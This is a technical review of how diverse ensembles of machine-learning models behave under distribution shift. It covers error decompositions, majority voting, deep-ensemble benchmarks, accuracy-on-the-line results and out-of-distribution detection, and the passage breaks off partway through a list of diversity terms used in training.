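# Ensemble diversity and pruning under distribution shift

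## Ensembles, diversity and distribution shift: definitions and arithmetic

An ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, that jointly produce one prediction. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each grown on a slightly different sample of the data. A deep ensemble is usually one neural network design trained several times from different random starting weights. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, if every juror is right independently, with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority verdict.

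Most of the theory assumes that a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on, but often it isn't. A diagnostic model trained on one hospital's scans may be used at another hospital, with different scanners and patients. Ensembles are reputed to hold up better than single models in such conditions. The usual explanation is that their members differ, so when one is wrong, the others outvote it or dilute its error. How far the reputation is deserved depends on which single model the ensemble is compared with. An ensemble may beat its average member and still lose to its best member, or to one larger model that takes about as much compute to run. The algebra of ensembles guarantees an improvement only over the average member, and even that guarantee fails when the members' predictions are combined by voting.

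### Terms

Averaging and voting are the common ways to combine members. For a numerical target, averaging means taking the mean of the members' outputs. For classification, it means taking the mean of the probabilities the members assign to each class. In a majority vote, each member predicts one class, and the class with the most votes wins. When there are more than two classes, the winner may have less than half the votes. A uniform ensemble keeps every available member and gives each the same weight.

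The source distribution is the one the training data come from, and the target distribution is the one the model faces at test. Distribution shift is any difference between them. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) splits it into two parts. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, as when night-time photographs of dogs replace daytime ones. Under concept shift, that relation changes. The paper's example is a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label reverses from training to test, so a model that relies on colour is systematically wrong. The paper calls the two parts "diversity shift" and "correlation shift" respectively; diversity shift is unrelated to the diversity of an ensemble. Real shifts can combine both.

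Predictive diversity is how much the members' outputs differ on the same inputs. Redundancy is a lack of diversity, where members make nearly the same predictions or errors. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure either. Bian and Chen (2019), in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, list more than a dozen measures and report that none has proved superior. Two simple measures are enough for now. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which a pair of members give different answers, and the double-fault rate is the share on which both are wrong.

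Pruning an ensemble means keeping only some of its members. This saves memory and computation, since every member has to be stored and run on every input, but a smaller ensemble can also be more accurate than the full one. Checking every subset is impractical beyond small pools, because thirty members have over a billion possible subsets. Bian and Chen sort the practical methods into those that rank members and keep the top few, those that cluster similar members and remove some from each cluster, and those that search for a subset optimising some objective.

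### Squared error: the ambiguity decomposition

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) gives the cleanest result about diversity, which concerns numerical predictions and squared error. The proof takes a few lines.

Take one input with true value $y$, members' predictions $f_1, \dots, f_M$, and their mean $\bar f$. Split each member's error into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

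$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar f - y)$ times the average of $(f_i - \bar f)$, and deviations from a mean average to zero, so it drops out. Rearranging what remains gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's error never exceeds the members' average error. The proof does not depend on the training data, so the identity holds for any input under any distribution shift.

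Suppose two members predict 2 and 6. The ensemble predicts their mean, 4, and the spread (the members' mean squared distance from that prediction) is also 4. If the truth is 4, each member has a squared error of 4 and the ensemble has none. If the truth is 7, the members' squared errors are 25 and 1, which average 13. The ensemble's squared error is 9, which is again 4 lower than the average but higher than the second member's.

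The spread was the same in both cases because it does not depend on the true labels. As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, one can therefore estimate it from unlabelled inputs. This is useful under shift, where unlabelled target data are often much easier to get than labels. A batch of target inputs is enough to estimate how much the ensemble improves on its average member there. The average member's error remains unknown without labels, but it must be at least as large as the spread, because the ensemble's error cannot fall below zero. Wide disagreement on the target therefore proves that the members are doing badly on average, but members that agree closely may still all be wrong.

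### Other losses and the Jensen gap

Classifiers that output probabilities usually face other losses, above all cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Much of the result carries over. For any strictly convex loss, Jensen's inequality puts the loss of an averaged prediction at or below the average of the members' losses. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, call the difference the Jensen gap and use it as their measure of predictive diversity:

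ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap.

The gap is zero when all members predict the same thing. For the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect forecast, the gap equals the variance of the members' predictions. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), published a year earlier by the same group, showed this result, which is the ambiguity decomposition in another setting.

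With cross-entropy, however, the gap between the average member loss and the ensemble's loss depends on the label, so unlabelled data are not enough to compute it. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which average to 0.7. If A is correct, the average member loss is 0.399 and the ensemble's loss is 0.357, a gap of 0.043. If B is correct, the average member loss is 1.498 and the ensemble's loss is 1.204, a gap of 0.294.

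Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace the problem to the way the members are combined. Each loss has its own natural combining rule, which they call the centroid combiner. It gives the prediction that minimises the average loss between itself and the members. For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy it is the normalised geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the networks' raw scores before they become probabilities. In the example it gives A a probability of 0.75, and the gain over the average member is 0.112 whichever class is correct. Wood and colleagues prove that, with the matching combiner, an exact decomposition with a diversity term that does not depend on the label holds for all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy.

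*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), on ensembles of AI forecasters, overlooks that last condition. It takes the arithmetic mean of the forecasts but cites the theorem to claim that, under a logarithmic score too, the ensemble's advantage over its average member exactly equals the members' disagreement. With an arithmetic mean the ensemble does have an advantage, but its size depends on the outcome as well as on the disagreement. Wood and colleagues claim only that their combiner makes the advantage equal the disagreement, not that it predicts better.

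### Why diversity is not free

Although diversity appears with a minus sign, maximising it may not reduce the ensemble's error, because the members' individual errors usually rise as they disagree more. If the other members are right, a member that moves away from them moves towards error. Krogh and Vedelsby came close to recommending maximum diversity ("We want the networks to disagree!"), but on the condition that the individual errors must not rise.

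If two ensemble members each give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the average member loss and the ensemble loss are both 0.105, and the Jensen gap, which measures diversity, is zero. If one member's probability drops to 0.1, the gap rises to 0.511, but the average member loss rises by 1.099, so the ensemble loss rises to 0.693. Increasing diversity in this way can raise the loss most when predictions are confident and correct. Abe and colleagues give this as one reason for the poor results of forcing large networks to make more diverse predictions.

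Krogh and Vedelsby saw this trade-off in their own experiment. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples and withheld a different part of the data from each, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. Withholding 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

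Wood and colleagues show that, averaged over repeated training, an ensemble's expected loss is its members' average bias plus their average variance minus diversity, apart from irreducible noise in the labels. Bias is the error of a member's typical prediction, and variance is how far its prediction scatters from one training run to the next. Adding members of the same kind leaves bias and variance fixed, so diversity accounts for all of the improvement. When they did this in experiments with bagging (training each member on a random resample of the data), the gain in accuracy tracked diversity almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.99 or more. When they instead held the ensemble at ten trees and varied the depth of the trees, the squared correlation fell to about 0.59, because bias and variance also changed. On handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units made a more diverse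 ensemble than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks was better. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, also cautions that more diversity is sure to help only if bias and variance stay fixed, and that most ways of producing it change all three.

So a correlation between diversity and ensemble gain, taken alone, is weak evidence for making members more diverse. It matters what else varied.

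### What shift does to an ensemble of like members

The ambiguity decomposition holds under any shift, but it does not say whether the spread will grow. For that it helps to write the error in terms of bias, variance and covariance, a form that Wood and colleagues credit to Ueda and Nakano (1996). Assume $M$ members of the same architecture and training recipe that differ only by chance. Covariance measures how far two members deviate together from their typical prediction. The variance of an average of $M$ such predictions contains $M$ variance terms and $M(M-1)$ covariance terms, all divided by $M^2$, so the expected squared error is

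$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}.$$

A single model's expected error is bias² plus variance. (Label noise would add the same constant to both.) Since covariance equals variance times the correlation $\rho$ between members, the last two terms also have the form

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{M}\,\bigl[1 + (M-1)\rho\bigr],$$

as in *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026), a paper on automated architecture search. Subtracting the ensemble's error from the single model's leaves a gain of $\frac{M-1}{M}(1-\rho)$ times the variance, which is also the expected spread. Bias has dropped out. Averaging like members does nothing about an error they all share.

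Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between members is 0.5, so their covariance is also 0.5. A single model has an error of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while the ensemble has an error of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Now suppose a shift either triples the variance, with the correlation unchanged, or adds 3 to bias².

| | One model | Five members | Gain from five | Three members |
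|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Variance tripled | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 added to bias² | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 3.77 |

The gain triples when the variance triples. When the bias grows, the gain stays at 0.4 but falls from over a third of a single model's error on the source to about a tenth of its error under the shift. Ramé and colleagues connect the two rows to the two kinds of shift by arguing, under simplifying assumptions, that covariate shift raises variance and concept shift raises bias. The match is imperfect even in their analysis, because target inputs of a kind wholly absent from the source also add to the bias.

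The last column shows how much random pruning raises the error. Going from five members to three raises it by 0.07 on the source and by 0.2, three times as much, once the variance has tripled. Someone who measured only the source error might well decide to drop two members, without anticipating the larger increase on the target. Under the shift in bias, the increase stays at 0.07.

Correlation between members limits the gain from ensembling. At a correlation of 1, the gain is zero for any number of members. At 0.5, an infinite ensemble would only reduce the source error to 0.6, so adding members beyond the fifth can lower it by at most 0.1 in total. The example also assumes that the correlation stays constant, but a real shift may change it. If the variance tripled and the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.83, the gain would be back at 0.4.

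A growing gain over the average member also doesn't show that ensembles are especially resistant to shift. A single larger model with the same bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.6 would have a source error of 0.7, equal to the ensemble's. If the shift tripled its variance as well, its error would rise to 1.9, still equal to the ensemble's, even though the ensemble's gain over its average member had grown.

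The arithmetic so far assumes that all members have the same bias and that pruning is random. Members from different model families can have different biases that partly cancel. For example, a model that always overshoots by 1 and another that always undershoots by 1 average to the truth. Wood and colleagues show that the ensemble's bias is then lower than the members' average bias, by an amount they call disparity. Ensembles could therefore still help under concept shift, provided that their members are wrong in different directions. Pruning also need not be random. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the optimal weight for a member can be zero if it is poor enough or correlated enough with the rest. Choosing which members to drop can therefore give better results than the table shows, though the choice is usually based on source data.

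### Votes

Voting uses only each member's top choice, so it loses the guarantee of doing at least as well as the average member. If three voters are each right 80% of the time on a two-class task, the accuracy of their majority vote depends on how their errors overlap.

| How the errors fall | Each pair both wrong | Each pair disagrees | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three always err together | 20% | 0% | 80% |
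| Errors are independent | 4% | 32% | 89.6% |
| Exactly two voters share every error | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| All err on 10% of items, one alone on another 30% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| No two voters ever err together | 0% | 40% | 100% |

With independent errors, the vote is right when all three voters are right (probability 0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), for a total of 0.896. In the 70% case, the three voters' error rates add up to 60%. Each failed item has exactly two errors, so 30% of the items fail, which is the most these error rates allow. Three identical voters would have scored 80%, so disagreement lowers accuracy here.

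The ensembles in the third and fourth rows have identical member accuracy, disagreement rate and double-fault rate, yet one vote scores 70% and the other 90%. No statistic computed from pairs can distinguish them. This fits a conjecture by Wood and colleagues, made about Bregman losses, that pairwise measures of diversity may be fundamentally limited. Negative dependence, where one voter tends to be right when another is wrong, can be better than independence. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) found that it is beneficial but has no straightforward relation to accuracy.

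Brown and Kuncheva (2010) account for the difference by dividing dissent from the majority into "good" and "bad" diversity. Dissent is good when the majority is right, because the wrong votes don't change the result, and bad when the majority is wrong, because the correct votes are outnumbered. The majority vote's error is the average member's error minus good diversity plus bad diversity. In the 70% case all the dissent is bad, so the vote's error is 20% + 10% = 30%. In the 90% case it is all good, so the error is 20% − 10% = 10%.

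One needs labels to tell whether disagreement between votes helps or hurts. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss counts errors, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's necessarily depends on the label, under any combining rule. On an unlabelled target, one can therefore count the disagreements but not tell whether they help. When numerical predictions are averaged instead, more spread always means a larger gain over the average member.

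Theisen and colleagues cite a general bound that the vote's error is at most twice the average member's. Large ensembles can approach this limit if just over half the members are wrong on every item the vote gets wrong. Such cases look contrived, and they rule them out with a condition they call competence. Roughly, it requires that items on which somewhat less than half the members err be at least as common as items on which correspondingly more than half err. They prove that, under this condition, a vote never does worse than its average member. The 70% example violates the condition, but the real ensembles they checked on held-out data, including random forests, image networks and fine-tuned language models, satisfied it.

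They also give a limit on how much a competent vote can gain. The relative reduction in error cannot exceed the expected disagreement between two randomly drawn members divided by the average error rate. Members that disagree much less often than they err therefore have little to gain from voting. The same amount of disagreement allows a smaller relative reduction when errors are more common, and both disagreement and error rates tend to change under shift.

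*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, defines the polarisation of an ensemble as the share of items on which more than half the members err, divided by the average of the squared fraction of members that err. Polarisation captures a difference that the pairwise measures miss, with a value of 2.25 in the 70% example and 0.75 in the 90% one. It never exceeds 2 for competent ensembles. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Kim and colleagues measured values near 4/3 across many training settings, and the pattern held on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. This suggests that the pathological overlaps do not appear as soon as the data change, but the shift is very mild because CIFAR-10.1 imitates the way the original images were gathered.

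A harsher shift can make a majority vote less accurate than its average member even when the members' errors are independent. Under Condorcet's theorem, voting improves on independent voters who are each right more than half the time, but does worse than they do when each is right less than half the time. Three independent voters at 80% accuracy score 89.6% together on the source data. Suppose that all three rely on a feature whose link to the label reverses in the target data, and that each falls to 40%. If their errors remain independent, the vote scores 35.2%. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) describes independence as rarely true in practice, and members that have learned the same feature are unlikely to satisfy it. If their errors coincided completely, the vote would score 40%, so the redundant ensemble would do better on this target than the independent one.

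## Identical networks on shifted image tests

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard recipe for deep ensembles. The networks start from different random weights and see the training examples in different random orders, and the ensemble averages their class probabilities. The paper recommends five networks by default. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

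Random starts are enough because a network can reach many different solutions depending on where it begins. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) compared networks trained from different random starts with networks sampled from the straight line between the weights of two networks that shared a start. The sampled networks made about twice as many shared errors, and their ensembles were less accurate under both voting and averaging.

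### The 2019 benchmark

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation under shift to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five intensities. This is covariate shift because corrupting an image doesn't change its correct label. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy of the methods compared. At larger shifts, the ensembles also had the best calibration, meaning that their confidence most closely matched their accuracy.

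The table gives the Brier score (lower is better) at three points in the range of corrupted test sets, from easier to harder.

| Corrupted test sets | One network | Ten members | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.175 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.050 |
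| ImageNet, median | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.066 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.079 |

The single network represents the average ensemble member. The ensemble's gain over it grows as the images get worse, as expected from the arithmetic when a shift raises variance. As a percentage of the single network's score, though, the gain falls from 32% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and stays near 9% on ImageNet.

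The ensemble looks weaker when judged by accuracy. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), a standard ensemble raised accuracy over a single network from 89.7% to 91.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images, removing 19% of the errors. At the harshest corruption it raised accuracy from 53.5% to 56.1%, removing only 5% of the errors. The ensemble was more accurate throughout, but from clean images to the harshest corruption its accuracy fell almost as much as the single network's, by 35.5 points compared with 36.1.

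Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the benefit. This agrees with the formula for $M$ similar members, in which the gain is proportional to $(M-1)/M$, so five members should get 80% of the gain of an unlimited number, and ten 90%. Dropping members at random from a very large deep ensemble therefore loses little of the gain until few are left.

Other methods beat the ensemble on some of the benchmark's tests. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights had better Brier scores than the ensemble. On advertising data, dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network and averaging the results) overtook the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical features were scrambled.

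Later comparisons mostly confirm the ranking on images, but also show that members need not be fully separate networks. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) built a more efficient ensemble by removing different attention heads, a type of internal component, from a transformer. This ensemble averaged 56.5% on corrupted ImageNet images against 57.1% for a deep ensemble, and was slightly ahead at the two harshest levels. But BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, behaved much like a single network in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), while a deep ensemble was again the most accurate on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10.

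These results don't establish that ensembles are especially resistant to shift, because ensembles are also more accurate on the source data. Ovadia and colleagues recognized this problem and tested single networks with twice as many filters. These were no more accurate than the ordinary networks at medium and high shift. This suggested that the ensemble's advantage was not just a matter of capacity, although they tried only one way of enlarging a network.

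### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on the source usually do better on the target too. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The points then fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 models, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.1% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet. For ImageNet models, it accounted for 99.6% on ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set.

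Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples only moved it along this line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified setting in which such a line must appear. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the noise by $\gamma$, and also displaces the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

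$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}),$$

with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever the classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly affects it. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% source accuracy gets about 81.5% on the target, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

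The theorem also covers ensembles that average the scores of several linear classifiers, because the average is itself a linear classifier. Such an ensemble must lie on the same line as its members, though it can be higher up the line.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already turned the idea into a measure. They fit a baseline $\beta$ to ordinary single models, which predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its target accuracy beyond that prediction:

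$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\bigr).$$

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the source to 75% on the target, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. If the baseline predicts target accuracies of 65% and 76% respectively, the first model has an effective robustness of 10 points and the second has none, yet the second is still more accurate on the target. For this reason, they also report relative robustness, the change in target accuracy from applying a technique to a given model. A technique can have positive relative robustness but no effective robustness.

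### Deep ensembles on the same line

Abe and colleagues found this for deep ensembles in their 2022 paper, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* Their single models were 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures, and 78 ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues. They also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and formed ensembles from four of the five runs. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, ImageNetV2 and corrupted versions of both original test sets.

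The ensembles beat their members on the targets. But they also beat them on the source, and their target accuracy was about what one would predict for a single model with the same source accuracy. On ImageNetV2, separate lines fitted to single models and to ensembles were nearly identical, and each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in error. The CINIC-10 fits were looser, at 88% for single models and 85% for ensembles. (The paper's appendix prints exactly the same regression figures for CIFAR-10.1, which looks like a copying error, so the looser fit may belong to only one of the two.)

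Cross-entropy and the Brier score gave the same result. The result also held for ensembles that mixed different architectures of similar accuracy, even though their members would be expected to differ more. On one measure of calibration, however, ensembles did somewhat better than expected on CIFAR-10.1 but not on the other two natural targets.

The evidence is weaker for severe corruption, where single models scatter away from the line and the ensembles overlap with them. That scatter could hide a modest advantage for ensembles.

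Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles directly with wider single networks:

| Target | Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Four ResNet-18 networks | 94.26% | 86.10% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | 86.26% |
| CINIC-10 | Four VGG-11 networks | 93.44% | 67.88% |
| CINIC-10 | Four GoogLeNet networks | 93.68% | 69.10% |
| CINIC-10 | One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.32% | 68.84% |

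The ResNet ensemble and the wide network are practically tied on both source and target. In the other rows, individual models stray from the trend in both directions. Four GoogLeNets did slightly better on CINIC-10 than the wide network despite a lower source accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, an ensemble of VGG-11 networks did worse than a smaller wide network that was about a point less accurate on the source.

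The ensemble and the wide network improved on much the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much lower each model's Brier score was than that of a single ResNet-18. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.81 on the source and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable because both reductions are measured against the same ResNet-18, but they were about as similar as the reductions from two equally accurate single networks or two equally accurate ensembles.

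Ensembling therefore improves on the average member. It probably improves on the best member too, since repeated runs of the wide networks differed by only a few tenths of a point, whereas ensembling added two to three points on corrupted CIFAR-10. The ensemble does not beat a larger single model, but Abe and colleagues matched the two on accuracy, not on the computing they required. They note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. Some larger network can match the ensemble, but not every larger network will, so their result is compatible with the failed double-width control of Ovadia and colleagues.

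### Where the line breaks

A model's position on the line is reassuring only if source and target accuracy follow a line, and on Camelyon17 they do not. This dataset contains tissue images, and its target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the source ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the target. On such data, the best member of an ensemble can be far more accurate than the average one, and source accuracy cannot be used to identify it. An ensemble could therefore improve a great deal on its average member and still be a poor choice.

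A linear fit can also be poor under a mathematically simple corruption. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the fit explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the fit explained 93%. This agrees with their theory, which assumes the shift preserves the shape of the data's covariance.

The relation between source and target accuracy can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten, longer retraining tended to raise source accuracy slightly and lower target accuracy. Training that rewards disagreement made the pattern easier to see because it produced a wider range of models. They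 also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes and pooled all ten networks, it disappeared from their own data, and the plot showed a vertical band of models with similar source accuracy and very different target accuracy.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. A model that uses those features to fit the wrong labels may score higher on the source data and lower when the features change.

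Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular tests show the line because they contain no harmful change in shortcut features, which predict the label in the source data but not in the target. When a test set does contain such a change, averaging over all its examples can hide it. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used target sets and found coherent groups of examples on which the line fails.

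The finding of Abe and colleagues is limited because higher source accuracy helps on the target in their natural test sets. If ensembles also behaved like single models where higher source accuracy hurts on the target, an ensemble that gained accuracy on the source would lose accuracy on the target. Whether plain ensembles do this when shortcuts are present has to be tested separately.

### Large pretrained models

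Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. It is now more common to take a large model pretrained on other data and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task at hand. Pretraining can move a model off the line, though it often doesn't. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

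Models trained on broader data depart most clearly from the line of ordinary ImageNet models. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, is well above that line on several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the training data. More examples from the same distribution raise accuracy but leave effective robustness unchanged. Taori and colleagues had likewise found that more diverse training data was the only intervention to help across several natural shifts, although one network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

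Larger models, like ensembles, appear to help under distribution shift by being more accurate to begin with. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing shifts, found that larger versions of one vision transformer lost less accuracy. However, the number of parameters no longer explained the improvement once the analysis controlled for in-distribution accuracy.

*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) identifies two problems with ensembling large pretrained models. Training and running several of them takes a lot of computation, and networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle close together, in the same low-loss region of weight space. A new random order of the training data then produces less variety than a new random initialization would. None of this recent work directly repeats the line comparison with ensembles of large pretrained models, so extending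 the result to them is a plausible inference.

### Why members disagree more on shifted images

Deep ensembles do disagree more on shifted images. The popular explanation is that the training data constrain the members less when inputs are unfamiliar, so they diverge. Abe and colleagues tested this by separating disagreement from the members' own uncertainty. If $p_i$ is the probability a model gives to class $i$, its uncertainty is

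$$U = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. For an averaged prediction,

ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + variance of the members' predictions.

Suppose two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probability is 0.7, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The difference, 0.08, is the variance.

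If unfamiliarity itself caused disagreement, the variance should be higher on target images than on source images with the same average member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues compared the two for thirteen ensembles of five networks and found almost no difference. The difference was usually a few per cent or less, or not statistically significant, with sporadic exceptions under synthetic corruption. The same comparison showed a large difference in a toy problem with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that becomes less certain far from its data, so the method can detect such an effect.

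The members therefore disagree more on the target mainly because more of its images make each of them unsure. They disagree just as much on hard source images. The variance among their predictions exactly equals the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member, so the larger gains under these shifts are about the size one would expect on source images of similar difficulty.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

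Classifying a shifted image correctly is a different task from detecting that an image belongs to none of the known classes. A blurred photo of a cat still has a correct label, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no correct label for a colonoscopy image, so the useful response is to flag it.

Ensembles help with this task too, but disagreement among their members is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested whether different scores could separate familiar images from nine collections of unfamiliar ones. Most of their scores use entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. They measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members'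 average entropy. The table gives the false-positive rate at the threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, so lower is better.

| Score | Mean of nine collections | iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|
| One network's entropy | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Members' average entropy | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Disagreement alone | 78.8% | 90.1% |

Disagreement between members was a worse warning signal than a single network's entropy. Members disagree strongly only when they make confident, conflicting predictions. Every member tends to have low confidence on unfamiliar images, so disagreement stays low on the images it should flag. Disagreement worked best on a collection of images chosen because a network makes confident errors on them.

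Xia and Bouganis explain the ensemble's advantage more simply. Each member is an imperfect detector, but the members fail on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Averaging a better score, computed from the networks' raw outputs, reduced the mean false-positive rate from 47.7% for one network to 43.4% for the ensemble. Differences between the members help here by cancelling errors, not by providing a warning signal.

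Models that classify better are not reliably better at detecting images they should not classify at all. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that detection improved with in-distribution accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of a standard network. Above that, the correlation was very slightly negative (−0.08). Accuracy on the line is a pattern in classification, and an ensemble's position on the line does not predict how well it will detect images it should not classify.

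## Training or choosing networks for greater diversity

The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only by chance. A random forest deliberately adds differences by restricting the data and features available to each tree, which makes the individual trees worse but the forest better. Researchers have often sought the same benefit in neural networks, either by rewarding disagreement during training or by combining networks of different designs. Abe and colleagues tested both approaches in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* and found that accepting weaker members in return for more diversity, which works for trees, usually fails for large networks.

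### Rewarding disagreement

In ordinary training each network minimises its own loss, which amounts to minimising the average member loss. Abe and colleagues trained the members together and added a diversity term:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{average member loss} + \gamma\, D(f_1, \dots, f_M).$$

Here $D$ measures how much the members' predictions differ on the training examples, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. A negative $\gamma$ encourages diversity, a positive one discourages it, and zero gives ordinary training. (The paper's general formula and one of its figure captions have the sign the other way round, but its results follow this convention.) They tried four versions of $D$:

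- the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the correct class, divided by a factor proportional to the largest of those probabilities
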